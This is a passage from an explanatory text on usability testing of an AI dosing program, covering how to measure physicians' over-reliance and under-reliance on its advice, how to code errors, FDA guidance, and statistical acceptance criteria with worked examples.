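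Unchecked following can also reveal a danger when a test seems to have gone well. Every physician might reject a dose 2.2 times too high because the number looks absurd, without checking the patient's weight. The same physicians could miss an underdose of 43 percent because it looks like an ordinary dose for a smaller patient.

Lyell and colleagues tracked this kind of checking in their prescribing experiment by logging which drug reference entries the 120 medical students opened. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* compares students who opened the relevant entry with those who did not. The table combines the simple and complex cases and leaves out the interrupted ones, so each column covers 240 cases.

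| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the entry for the dangerous medicine | 47% | 44% | 15% |
| Missed the danger after opening it | 35% | 8% | 46% |
| Missed the danger without opening it | 57% | 9% | 83% |

When the system wrongly flagged a safe medicine, students were much less likely to look up the dangerous one. The researchers assigned the alerts to cases at random, so the alerts very probably caused this drop. They also think the reduced checking very likely led to more errors. This is plausible but less certain, because students chose whether to open an entry, and the more careful ones may have both checked more and made fewer errors.

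In 49 percent of cases, students opened the entry for the safe medicine that the system had flagged, perhaps because the alert gave direct access to it. Of those who opened it, 46 percent still wrongly withheld the medicine, compared with 83 percent of those who did not open it. If physicians respond similarly, a warning about the kidney value might lead them to check that value but not the weight.

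The cases with correct alerts come closest to showing students following alerts without checking them. In 122 of these 240 cases, students avoided the dangerous medicine without opening its entry. Students who opened no entry avoided the error 43 percent of the time without alerts and 91 percent of the time with correct alerts, so some probably knew the medicine was dangerous, but many were probably relying on the alert. A test that recorded only errors would have missed this reliance.

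### Can it be rational not to check?

One objection is that physicians would waste time if they checked a program that is nearly always right. Checking is worthwhile only if:

**chance that the advice is wrong × chance that a check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of checking**

Suppose a check takes ten seconds, the program errs in 3 of every 100 recommendations, and checking would expose two of those three. Checking 100 doses takes about 17 minutes, or eight minutes for each error caught, which is clearly worth it to prevent kidney damage. But if the program erred in only 3 of every 10,000 recommendations, physicians would spend about 14 hours on each error caught, and other patients might need that time more. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* itself calls verifying every prescription "impractical and undesirable".

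The objection is a good reason not to treat unchecked following as a use error, but the maker still needs to know how often it happens. The maker's risk analysis lists the weight shown beside the dose as a protection against overdoses, which works only if somebody reads it. If physicians don't look at the weight in four out of ten cases, it doesn't protect those patients, even if the physicians have good reasons.

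The maker also has much control over how long a check takes. If the earlier weight appears beside the current one, a check may take one second instead of ten, and physicians have less reason to skip it.

When physicians follow recommendations without checking the patient data, testers should also report cases with ordinary and unusual values separately. A physician who accepts a weight of 72 kilograms without checking it but investigates one of 154 is using limited time well. Selective checking can still miss problems, because a weight of 40 kilograms typed instead of 70 may not look unusual, and a normal kidney result that is three weeks old does not look unusual either.

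### A coding scheme

The FDA asks makers to state in the test plan how they will define, identify, record and report use errors and other problems. For the dosing program, the main codes could be:

| Code | Example | Type of event |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose ordered | Signs an order for 2.2 times the right dose and moves on | Use error |
| Ordered, then cancelled | Signs the overdose, sees the earlier weight while writing a note, and cancels before the nurse prepares the drug | Close call |
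| Entered, then changed before signing | Presses "Use this dose," notices the weight on the order form and corrects the dose | Close call |
| Rejected after checking | Compares 154 kilograms with 70 and orders the dose for 70 | Success |
| Followed unchecked | Orders the right dose for an 80-kilogram patient without looking at the weight | Success, recorded separately |
| Harm stopped by another person or system | Signs the overdose, and a pharmacist calls to question it | Use error and near-miss |

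Testers also need codes for the common outcomes of following advice after checking it and rejecting advice without checking it. One case can have more than one code. For example, a physician who orders the overdose without looking at the weight has both ordered a wrong dose and followed advice unchecked. The acceptance criteria should specify how much each code counts toward passing the test.

The coders should also note whether a wrong order matches the recommendation. In the prescribing experiment, 314 of the 1,049 errors were unrelated to the planted errors, and most of these were transcription errors. A physician who means to order 1,000 milligrams and types 10,000 has made a serious use error, but not because of over-reliance.

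The scheme also needs a way to record actions that the test's designers did not anticipate. Lyell and colleagues told students to leave out any medicine they thought was dangerous, but in 43 instances students appeared to have replaced a medicine with another that was not on the list.

If each case ends when the physician signs the order, testers will record a completed error even when the physician would have cancelled the order soon afterwards. Physicians should be able to cancel the order for as long as a nurse would normally take to prepare the drug, and to return to it while treating the next patient.

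Harm stopped by somebody else needs its own code, as an experiment in intensive care shows. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had 38 physicians each treat six simulated patients in a mock hospital ward. The researchers invented the AI's dose recommendations and made two of the six unsafe. Physicians said whether they would stop each recommendation if the system were about to carry it out automatically. They said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe ones. Including physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion raises the figure to 92 percent, and the paper's abstract describes both responses as rejections.

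The researchers assume that the senior colleague would have stopped the unsafe dose, and they are probably right. But in about seven of the 76 unsafe cases, the patient's safety depended on somebody who was not in the experiment, and a hospital without a senior physician available at 4 a.m. would not have that protection. Testers of the dosing program should therefore report how often the physician prevented the harm and how often somebody else did. An actor playing the pharmacist should question only the orders that a real pharmacist would see and question in time.

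### Finding out what physicians did

Click logs and screen recordings are the best evidence of what physicians entered, changed, signed and cancelled. They also show whether a physician opened the "details" panel, but not whether they read it. If the weight is already on the main screen, physicians can check it without clicking, so a click log won't record the check. The maker can't hide the weight behind a button to make checks easier to log, because the test has to use the final design.

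Measuring how long physicians look at the evidence would probably add little, because students who missed a danger spent nearly as much of their time in the drug reference (about 25 percent) as those who caught it (28 percent).

Video of the room captures checks that leave no trace on the computer. A physician might look at the patient, ask the nurse for the weight, or work out the dose on paper. Without video, testers could wrongly conclude that these physicians followed the advice without checking it.

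Eye tracking can show whether a physician looked at a weight on the main screen. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 medical students and doctors looked for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. An AI gave wrong advice on six. Half of the participants could open a card that identified which part of the X-ray to inspect. The researchers used a visual marker before each case to match the gaze recording with the click log, and counted how often participants looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray.

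When the advice was wrong, participants who had the card switched between the two more often and looked at the X-ray for longer. They also seemed less likely to show what Han and colleagues call "no-verify adopt," which is similar to unchecked following, although the researchers treat that finding as exploratory. The researchers' method worked well with a fixed screen layout, and they lost only 59 of 1,343 cases to poor eye tracking.

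Eye tracking is less reliable when people walk around. Festor and colleagues obtained usable gaze data from only 19 of their 38 physicians, because the glasses could not detect some people's pupils, calibration failed or the connection dropped. They found no evidence that this biased the sample, but 32 percent of the physicians with usable data were senior, compared with 55 percent of all participants. A summative test with 15 physicians is too small to lose half of its evidence on checking. Physicians who know about the eye tracking may also check more carefully than usual.

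In the same experiment, physicians did not look at the patient's chart or monitor more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, yet they stopped most of the unsafe ones. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose before seeing the AI's advice, so many may not have needed to look again. For the dosing program, coders should therefore count a look at the weight at any point in the case, including before the recommendation appears.

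**Observers' notes** are useful for recording hesitation, confusion and anything the cameras miss. Observers should write down actions, such as "opened details and closed it at once," and leave explanations for later. A note that a physician "didn't care about the weight" is a guess that could influence everyone who reads it.

Interviews are the best source of people's reasons for what they did, but a poor guide to what they looked at. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found no correlation between how useful the 19 physicians with usable gaze data rated four types of AI explanation and how much they looked at each. The physicians rated one type lowest, at 1.4 out of 4, but looked at it most relative to its size. Gaze does not measure usefulness, because people may look longer at something that confuses them.

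Thinking aloud is no substitute, because the FDA bars it from summative tests. Nagendran and colleagues note that it can also add to cognitive load, which would be a particular problem in a test of how load affects reliance.

The interview therefore comes after all the cases. The FDA suggests starting with the device as a whole, then discussing each critical task, and finally asking about each observed error or problem: "What happened? How did that happen?" The interviewer should not judge the answers. To help physicians remember one patient out of ten, the interviewer can show the screen as it first appeared. It also helps to ask about some cases that went well, so that physicians don't assume they made a mistake in every case they are asked about.

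Interviews and observations often conflict. According to the FDA, a user may make several errors without noticing any, but more commonly, a user makes no errors and still points out something confusing. When a physician says "I checked the weight" but neither the recordings nor the notes show any sign of it, testers should keep both the statement and the observational record. The recordings are usually better evidence of what the physician did, while the statement may explain why the physician felt confident.

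### Agreement between coders

Whether a physician checked the weight is partly a matter of judgment, so two people should code the recordings independently. Ideally, they see each case only up to the moment before the order and don't know whether the advice was right.

Suppose two coders watch 100 cases in which physicians followed the program's advice.

| | Coder B: unchecked | Coder B: checked | Total |
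|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: unchecked | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Coder A: checked | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

They agree in 86 cases, but some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for it:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

If the coders had assigned their codes at random in the same proportions, they would both have chosen "unchecked" in 0.30 × 0.28 = 8.4 percent of cases and "checked" in 0.70 × 0.72 = 50.4 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 58.8 percent, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.588) ÷ (1 − 0.588), or 0.66. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

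This level of agreement is reasonable for a difficult judgment, but the 14 disagreements may come from a vague definition. Perhaps one coder counted a glance at the corner of the screen as a check and the other did not. The testers should settle such questions on pilot recordings before the test. After the test, a third person can resolve the remaining disagreements, and the maker should report the kappa calculated before that step.

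Kappa is unreliable for rare events. Suppose two coders each find two cancelled orders in 100 cases, with no overlap. They agree in 96 percent of cases, yet kappa is about −0.02. If they had found one order in common, kappa would be 0.49. For close calls and overdoses, a list of every disagreement and how the testers resolved it is more informative. Many of these disagreements should be easy to settle from the click log.

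### From an event to its root cause

The FDA wants makers to trace each serious error or close call to the part of the interface involved. "The physician was careless" is not a useful root cause, because the maker can't redesign the physician. The analysis has to continue until it reaches something the maker can change. For the dosing program, it might look like this:

| What the physician did | Explanation in the interview | Feature involved | Possible change |
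|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the overdose without looking at the weight | "I assumed the program had checked it" | Nothing marks the weight as unverified | Add "from record, not verified" |
| Looked at the weight and ordered the overdose | "I saw a number, but it didn't strike me as wrong" | The two weights are in different parts of the screen | Show "154 kg now, 70 kg last month" on one line |
| Ordered the overdose, then cancelled it | "The summary said 154, and he's half that size" | The summary appears only after signing | Show the summary before signing |
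| Dismissed a correct warning about the weight | "It comes up for every heavy patient" | The warning appears too often | Compare with the earlier weight before warning |

The cancelled order is as informative as the two overdoses because it shows that a display worked but appeared late. The dismissed warning resembles one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, in which a user ignores a device's overheating warning after repeated false alarms. The suggested remedies in that example include reducing the false alarms.

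In another FDA example, which is even closer to the dosing program, users enter patients' weights in pounds because they can't tell that the device accepts only kilograms. The remedy is to make the units more noticeable. The maker of the dosing program could not do this if the weight field belonged to the hospital's record system. It would have to make the resulting error easier for physicians to catch, and tell the hospital about the field.

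Participants who make no error can help identify the cause of other participants' errors. In another FDA example, three participants start flushing an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient because the options on the screen confuse them. Two others report the same confusion although they do the task correctly. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again, and no participant makes the error or reports difficulty.

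Sometimes changing the interface is unlikely to help. The FDA describes participants who read the warning but still skip the disinfectant wipe before a finger-prick blood test, saying "that's just not how I do it." It considers the remaining risk acceptable because further changes would probably not reduce the error and the benefits of the blood glucose meter outweigh the risk of infection.

A physician might similarly say, "I never check the weight, the nurses do that." The maker would have a weaker case for leaving the program unchanged, because software can do things a printed warning can't, such as withholding the dose until somebody confirms a weight that has more than doubled in a month.

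### When the test caused the error

Some errors occur only because the test differs from real use. The FDA allows makers to call these "test artifacts" if interviews with participants show that unrealistic conditions caused them. In its example, a participant does not check a component's expiration date because they did not expect the test to use expired components. The FDA's sample analysis requires no redesign.

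That reasoning could excuse almost any case of over-reliance. A physician who ordered the overdose might say, "I assumed you had typed in the right weights." This may be true, but physicians also assume that weights in a real hospital record are right, and the test is meant to find out what happens when they are wrong. The maker should dismiss the error as an artifact only if it can identify a specific difference between the test and the workplace that explains the error.

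Suppose the hospital's record system displays a patient's earlier weights, but the test version failed to load them. A physician who tried to open them, saw an error message and then accepted the recommended overdose lacked evidence that would have been available at work. The click log would support this explanation, and the maker could repair the simulation and repeat the case with new participants. A physician who never tried to open the earlier weights would have a much weaker claim that the simulation was at fault.

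The same standard should apply to successes. A physician may say they caught the overdose only because "I knew there had to be a trick somewhere." That success is as artificial as an error caused by a broken record. If the maker excludes artificial errors but keeps artificial successes, over-reliance will look rarer than it is. The coders should look for artifacts in both, and the maker should report the results with and without the affected cases. The FDA warns that many such explanations may mean the test conditions influenced participants too much, and the maker might then have to repeat the test under more realistic conditions.

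## Setting the acceptance criteria

Once the testers have coded every error and close call, the maker has to decide whether the results are good enough. It should set the acceptance criteria for this decision before the test begins, because a company with a finished product can find reasons to tolerate almost any result. People disagree about whether these criteria should include numerical limits, such as "no more than 20 percent of physicians order the recommended overdose."

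In its 2016 guidance, the FDA opposes setting limits on how often use errors may occur in the final test, which it calls "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise". Testers record use errors to find out which part of the interface caused them, not to measure their frequency. This passage is in an appendix on sample sizes, which Research Collective does not list among the parts changed in August 2026, so the FDA's position very probably still stands.

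The FDA takes a different approach to studies of how well an AI performs. In its 2025 draft AI guidance, it asks makers to set clinically justified criteria for success and failure in advance and to recruit enough participants to test them. It also expects a 95 percent confidence interval, which is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, and generally does not accept a percentage alone as the main result. The agency's device center plans to finalize the draft, according to MedTech Dive.

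Over-reliance could belong under either approach. Following a wrong dose recommendation is something a user does with an interface, but it also affects the performance of what the FDA's draft calls the "Human-AI team." The draft says that performance validation may need to test whether users do at least as well with the device as without it. It treats human factors validation separately, as testing whether all intended users can consistently use the device safely. It does not say where over-reliance belongs.

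Makers should also check the 2025 edition of HE75, an American standard on human factors in medical devices. Its section on usability testing has updated recommendations on acceptance criteria and now aligns with FDA guidance, according to HHF, a human factors group whose directing manager co-chairs the standard's committee.

### The case against numerical limits

The argument for purely qualitative criteria has four premises:

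1. The test is meant to improve the interface, and an error rate does not show what to change.
2. If a better design could prevent an error that might kill a patient, the error is unacceptable however rare it is.
3. A test with 15 participants cannot measure a rate precisely.
4. Makers would use a numerical limit as an excuse to leave errors unexplained.

The fourth premise comes from experience. *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses*, a set of slides by Israelski, a human factors director at the drug company AbbVie, gives an example of a criterion the FDA would not accept: 90 percent of first-time users with minimal training can program an infusion pump in under five minutes. According to the slides, manufacturers "tried to game the system" by reporting that they had beaten such targets without explaining the risk from the failures they had seen.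 The maker of the dosing program could do the same. If the limit were 20 percent and six of 32 physicians (19 percent) ordered the overdose, the program would pass and its maker would not have to find out what those six had misunderstood.

The first two premises are sound, and the maker should adopt them. The third is a reason to recruit more people if the maker wants a rate. The fourth is a good argument against replacing an explanation with a number, but it is much weaker if the maker has to provide both.

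The second premise is also incomplete because it covers only errors that a better design could prevent. The FDA allows serious use errors to remain if the maker shows that reducing them further is impossible or impractical and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Weighing benefits against a risk is hard without some idea of how often the error will happen. A designer can sometimes eliminate an error, for example by giving two tubes connectors that don't fit each other. But no screen will make every physician reject every wrong dose, so a program that gives advice will nearly always have some remaining risk to weigh.

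### The case for numerical limits

Supporters of a limit on over-reliance can argue as follows:

1. Some physicians will follow some wrong recommendations whatever the design.
2. A rule that nobody may do so would therefore fail every program, or encourage makers to plant errors that nobody could miss.
3. The number of patients harmed depends on how often physicians follow wrong advice.
4. Unless the maker sets a limit in advance, it can call any rate acceptable afterwards.

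Israelski points out that the FDA expects statistical criteria for other safety properties, such as sterility and drug stability. On this view, over-reliance is a measurable hazard like any other.

These premises are plausible, but the argument also assumes that the rate of over-reliance in the test resembles the rate at work. Unlike a drug's stability, which testers can measure under standard conditions, over-reliance depends on the physicians, the staged load and above all the planted errors. A maker could probably halve the rate by choosing errors that are easier to spot. A limit is therefore meaningful only if the maker also commits in advance to a rule for choosing the cases, such as selecting them in rough proportion to the errors the program actually makes.

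The maker can combine the two approaches. It explains every serious error in the summative test and doesn't use a low error rate to excuse any of them, though it can treat a high rate as evidence against the design. If it also wants to claim that over-reliance is below some limit, it runs a larger reliance study with the same screens and kinds of cases. The summative test should come first because it is cheaper and may lead to a redesign that would make the larger study's results obsolete.

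### Where the number 15 comes from

The FDA bases its minimum of 15 participants on research into finding usability problems. The agency cites a 2003 study by Faulkner in which 60 people with varying computer experience used the same software. For each sample size, Faulkner compared the share of known problems found in 100 samples.

| Participants | Average share of problems found | Share found by the worst sample |
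|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Doubling the sample from 15 to 30 raises the share of problems found by only about two percentage points on average, so the FDA regards 15 as a practical minimum. It also warns against formulas for the "correct" sample size, because they assume that the chance of encountering each problem is known, is the same for everyone, and doesn't depend on which other problems a person encounters. The FDA considers all three assumptions false in practice. Faulkner's percentages describe a single piece of software, so a maker can't assume that 15 physicians will find 97 percent of the problems with a dosing program.

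To find a problem, the testers need only one participant to run into it. Israelski gives the standard formula, in which p is the chance that any one participant has the problem and n is the number of participants:

**chance of finding the problem = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a quarter of all physicians would follow a given overdose recommendation, a test with 15 physicians has a 99 percent chance of showing at least one doing so. The chance falls to 79 percent if one in 10 would follow it, 54 percent if one in 20 would, and 14 percent if one in 100 would.

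Estimating a rate is much harder. If one of 15 physicians orders the overdose, the true rate could be from 0.2 to 32 percent. This uncertainty matters a great deal if the maker wants to claim that over-reliance is rare, but it matters little for improving the screen. A physician who explains that the two weights were too far apart has told the maker what to fix, whether 2 or 30 percent of colleagues would make the same mistake.

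### How many physicians a low rate requires

Suppose all 15 physicians reject the overdose. If the true rate of over-reliance were 18.1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.819 multiplied by itself 15 times, or 5 percent. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller still. The test therefore gives good evidence that over-reliance is below 18.1 percent, but not that it is below 10. This figure is called a one-sided 95 percent upper limit, and when nobody errs, the formula is:

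**upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Physicians tested, none of whom followed wrong advice | Upper limit on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

If one physician follows the overdose recommendation, the maker needs 93 physicians instead of 59 to show a rate below 5 percent. The FDA's draft on AI typically uses two-sided intervals, which leave a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side. By that standard, the maker needs 72 physicians without a mistake to show a rate below 5 percent and 368 to show a rate below 1 percent.

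The result also depends on whether the test requires proof that the product meets its target or proof that it doesn't. Israelski describes two ways to test a target of at least 90 percent success. An optimistic test assumes that the product meets the target unless the data prove otherwise. With 15 participants, the product can pass with up to four failures. If physicians actually followed the overdose recommendation 30 percent of the time, the dosing program would still pass about half the time.

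A pessimistic test assumes that the product misses the target unless the data prove otherwise. Fifteen successes in a row would then be too few, and the maker would need at least 29. Israelski suggests the optimistic test only for tasks that don't affect safety, reasoning that the maker has already improved the design through several rounds of formative tests. For safety-critical tasks, Israelski expects no use errors with clinical consequences and wants makers to explain every failure.

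A claim that over-reliance is below a limit needs to rest on a pessimistic estimate of the over-reliance rate, because patients are the ones harmed if the manufacturer is wrong. Showing that even this estimate is below the limit takes many participants. Israelski estimates that a usability test with the statistical power of a clinical trial would need hundreds or thousands of participants, and concludes that qualitative criteria are less of a burden on manufacturers.

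### Why more cases are no substitute for more physicians

A maker might try to save money by giving each physician several cases with wrong advice, but decisions by the same person tend to be alike. A physician given four such cases may catch or miss all four errors depending on whether they look at the weight. Sixty decisions from 15 physicians are therefore weaker evidence than 60 decisions from 60 physicians, and may not be enough to show an error rate below 5 percent even if nobody errs.

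Statisticians call this clustering. They describe how alike the decisions are with a correlation from 0 (no more alike than decisions by different people) to 1 (always the same). For m cases per physician, the usual adjustment is:

**effective number of decisions = total decisions ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × correlation]**

With four cases and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1.9, so the 60 decisions carry about as much information as 32 independent ones. If nobody followed wrong advice, the upper limit on the rate of following it would be about 9 percent instead of 5 percent.

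Adding cases per physician soon stops helping because, at this correlation, 15 physicians can never provide more information than 50 independent decisions. A maker that wants to show a rate below 5 percent therefore has to recruit more physicians. It also has to estimate the correlation from pilot sessions or earlier studies, since a test in which nobody errs gives no information about it.

The FDA's draft likewise warns that ignoring the correlation between repeated measurements on one patient can produce misleadingly narrow confidence intervals. It mentions two remedies, analytic methods for clustered data and the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the result varies. In a reliance study, the bootstrap should resample physicians, each with all their decisions, rather than single decisions.

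One planted error can make a physician more alert to the next, so a manufacturer that wants to estimate over-reliance in clinical practice should base its main result on the first wrong recommendation each physician sees.

### Deriving a limit from harm

A limit of 20 percent would be arbitrary unless the maker could say why 30 percent is too high. One way to justify it is to estimate how many patients would be harmed:

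**serious harm per recommendation = AI error rate × over-reliance rate × chance that a followed error causes serious harm**

Suppose the dosing program recommends a wrong dose in 3 percent of cases, and one in ten of the wrong doses that physicians follow causes serious harm. At the 40 percent over-reliance found under load in the invented study, 12 patients per 10,000 would be seriously harmed (0.03 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.0012). At the 20 percent found in the quiet room, the number would be 6 per 10,000.

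The maker then needs a figure to compare these with, ideally from physicians who treat the same patients under the same conditions without the program. Suppose these physicians' mistakes would seriously harm 10 patients in 10,000, and that physicians who reject the program's advice do as well as those who never had it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume load does not change this rate.

| Patients seriously harmed per 10,000 | No program | Program, quiet | Program, under load |
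|---|---|---|---|
| Physician followed wrong advice | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Physician chose the dose alone | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 14 |

In this example, the program makes patients safer in a quiet department but less safe in a busy one. With under-reliance at 15 percent, the program stops being an improvement when over-reliance reaches about 28 percent. The maker could set the limit for over-reliance at 20 percent to leave a margin for error.

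The same calculation gives a limit on under-reliance. If physicians rejected every recommendation, wrong advice would harm nobody, but the total would be 10 per 10,000, the same as without the program. With over-reliance at 20 percent, the program stops being an improvement once physicians reject about 39 percent of its correct recommendations. With under-reliance also at a limit of 20 percent, the program would keep about half the benefit it would have if physicians followed every correct recommendation.

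One objection is that two of the three factors are little better than guesses. If the chance of serious harm were 5 or 20 percent instead of 10, the figure under load would be 6 or 24 per 10,000. The maker should report a range and check whether its limit still makes sense at the high end. The comparison between quiet and load is more reliable. If the program's error rate and the chance of harm are the same in both conditions, doubling over-reliance doubles the harm from wrong advice, whatever those two factors are.

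The formula also assumes that all errors are equally easy to catch. If physicians cannot notice one in three errors, as when the laboratory swaps two blood samples, they will all follow those errors, and the harm under load rises from 12 to 18 per 10,000. Physicians without the program would act on the swapped result too, so the maker has to count such errors both with and without the program. When errors differ in how visible or dangerous they are, the maker should calculate the harm from each type separately and add the results.

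### Criteria for the dosing program

The maker could write the following criteria into its test plan, for a test with 32 physicians who each see one recommended overdose in quiet conditions and one under load.

| Subject | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Serious use errors | The maker traces each one to its cause. None remains that a better interface could prevent or reduce. |
| Over-reliance under load | No more than 20 percent |
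| Rise in over-reliance from quiet to load | No more than 10 percentage points |
| Under-reliance and non-use under load | Physicians reject, or never open, no more than 20 percent of right recommendations |
| Near-misses | The maker analyzes each close call like a use error. If two physicians have one for the same reason, it changes the design or justifies leaving it alone. If somebody else prevents the harm, the event counts as a use error. |

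The first criterion applies even if only one physician errs and every rate is well below its limit. It is essentially the FDA's requirement. A maker should present the numerical limits to the agency as additional evidence and still explain every error.

The criteria also need a limit on the rise in over-reliance under load, because a simulated load may be milder than a real night shift. Over-reliance that climbs from 2 percent in quiet conditions to 18 percent under moderate load meets the 20 percent limit but could well exceed it in a busier department. Under the assumptions above, each 10-point rise means three more seriously harmed patients per 10,000. A limit on the rise alone would not be enough, because a program that misled 60 percent of physicians in both conditions would meet it.

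The under-reliance limit includes recommendations that physicians never open, because otherwise a program could pass because nobody used it. Some physicians who ignore the program will choose a safe dose anyway. Their cases count toward the limit only to prevent the maker from claiming a benefit that the program did not provide, and are not treated as physician errors.

A single close call should not fail the program, because an order summary that leads physicians to cancel an overdose is working as intended, and a maker that feared close calls might remove it. Close calls should still count, because a physician who notices the mistake in the test may not notice it on the next shift. The threshold of two is a judgment. One physician's slip may come from an unusual habit, but when two of 32 make the same slip, the display is a more likely cause.

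There is no separate limit on how often physicians may follow the advice without checking it, since it can be reasonable to trust a very accurate program. But if physicians usually follow the advice without looking at the displayed weight, the manufacturer should stop counting that display as a protection against overdoses.

Comparing the observed rate with each numerical limit can give three results. If the observed rate is above the limit, the maker has to find out why, and then either change the design or show in a larger study that the true rate is below it. If the upper confidence bound is below the limit, the program has met the criterion. Any result in between is inconclusive and does not count as a pass.

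With 32 physicians, undecided results will be common. To meet the over-reliance limit under load, no more than two of the 32 can follow the overdose recommendation, which gives an upper confidence limit of 18.4 percent. The limit on the rise in over-reliance from quiet to load is even harder to meet. If one physician erred only under load and another only in quiet, the upper confidence limit on the rise would be slightly above 10 points.

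The larger reliance study has to settle these cases. If the true rate of over-reliance is 10 percent, the maker needs about 90 physicians for an 80 percent chance of showing that it is below 20 percent. If load has no effect on average but a fifth of physicians still respond differently in the two conditions, the maker needs about 125 for the same chance of showing that over-reliance rises by less than 10 percentage points under load.

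Requiring a program to meet all the limits does not make it easier for a dangerous one to pass, but a good one may fail by bad luck. If a good program has an 80 percent chance of meeting each of three limits, and the results are independent, it has only a 51 percent chance of meeting all three. The maker can raise this chance by recruiting more physicians, but should not drop a limit after seeing the results.

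### Applying the criteria to the invented study

In the invented study of thirty physicians, most of those who ordered the overdose said in interviews that they had not noticed the patient's earlier weight. Three physicians signed the overdose but cancelled it when the order summary showed the weight. The testers counted those three as rejections in the over-reliance rate because their final orders were safe.

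| Subject | Limit | Observed | Upper confidence limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable serious use errors | None | 6 overdoses in quiet, 12 under load | | Not met |
| Over-reliance under load | 20% | 40% | 57% | Not met |
| Rise in over-reliance | 10 points | 20 points | 37 points | Not met |
| Under-reliance under load | 20% | 15% | 24% | Undecided |
| Close calls with the same cause | Fewer than 2, or a justification | 3 | | Redesign |

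The first row alone would block the release, because moving the earlier weight next to the current one would probably prevent some of these overdoses. The figures also show that the problem is large and may be worse in the conditions where physicians will often use the program.

The maker can't yet claim that physicians will use the program's good advice often enough. The under-reliance rate in the test was 15 percent, which would be acceptable if it were the true rate. But the 120 decisions came from 30 physicians, who made four each. If decisions by the same physician have a correlation of 0.3, the 120 provide about as much information as 63 independent decisions, and the true rate could be as high as 24 percent.

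### Why a non-significant difference is not a pass

A maker might prefer a different criterion for the effect of load, such as "no statistically significant rise in over-reliance." The invented study would meet it. Eight physicians followed the overdose recommendation only under load and two only in the quiet room, so McNemar's test gives p = 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The program would pass even though twice as many physicians ordered an overdose under load as in the quiet room.

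But this result does not show that load is harmless. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rise runs from about −1 to 40 percentage points, so the data are consistent with both a harmless program and a very dangerous one. The test also had little chance of detecting a real effect. If four out of five physicians whose response changed erred only under load, a test in which ten physicians changed their response would reach significance only 38 percent of the time.

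The criterion would also reward makers for running small tests. Suppose only 15 physicians took part, and five of them followed the overdose under load but not in quiet, while nobody did the reverse. Over-reliance would have risen by 33 percentage points, but five changes in the same direction are too few for significance (p = 0.06), so the maker could report that load made no significant difference.

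A limit on the size of the rise avoids this problem because the maker has to show that the rise is small, which is harder to do with a small test. The limit will sometimes cause a false alarm. In a study like the invented one, if load had no effect and ten physicians changed their response at random, the observed rise would exceed 10 points about 17 percent of the time. The maker would then have to investigate a harmless program or pay for a larger study, which is reasonable given that the limit is meant to prevent the release of a dangerous program.

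### Redesign and retest

After the failed test, the maker has to fix the cause of the errors and test again. Suppose it adds the line "154 kg now, 70 kg last month" above the recommended dose. It can try out the line in formative sessions before repeating the summative test. The FDA does not accept a promise to correct a known design flaw in a later version if the flaw could cause harm that the maker could reduce now. The agency also says that serious use errors in summative testing may mean that the maker did too little analysis and formative testing earlier.

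The retest needs new physicians, because the first group has learned about the planted errors. If the change affects only some aspects of use, the FDA allows the retest to focus on those. But the maker also has to show that the change has not created new unacceptable risks, and displaying the weight more prominently could create them in two ways. Physicians might halve a correct dose for a patient who really weighs 154 kilograms. They might also check the weight, feel reassured and overlook a kidney result that is three weeks old. The medical students in the prescribing experiment made a similar mistake when they looked up the medicine that the alert had flagged and missed the dangerous one. The retest should therefore include a wrong weight, an unusual but correct weight and an outdated kidney result, all under cognitive load.

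For devices already on the market, the FDA suggests showing participants the old and new designs and asking whether the change would prevent the error and whether it could cause other difficulties. The maker of the dosing program could ask the same questions in the retest, but only after the physicians have finished all the cases.

Suppose two of the 32 new physicians still order the overdose under load. The program now meets the over-reliance limit, but the maker has to explain both errors. If one physician says, "I thought last month's weight was the typo," the maker has more to do, because the screen could ask for confirmation whenever two weights differ this much. If the other saw both weights, understood that the new one was wrong and then selected the wrong patient's dose after an interruption, that error has a different cause and may need a different fix. The maker may argue that the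 benefits outweigh the remaining risk only when further changes are impossible or impractical. At this rate of over-reliance, wrong advice would seriously harm about 2 patients in 10,000, while physicians' own mistakes without the program would seriously harm 10 in 10,000.

The maker also has to report every test, including the failures. A program with a 20 percent chance of passing by luck has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once if the maker runs the same test five times without changing anything. In its draft on AI, the FDA asks makers to justify any repeated test and not to adjust the model opportunistically in response to the results. The same rule makes sense for the screen, so each retest should follow a specific change, made for a reason that the maker recorded before recruiting the new physicians.
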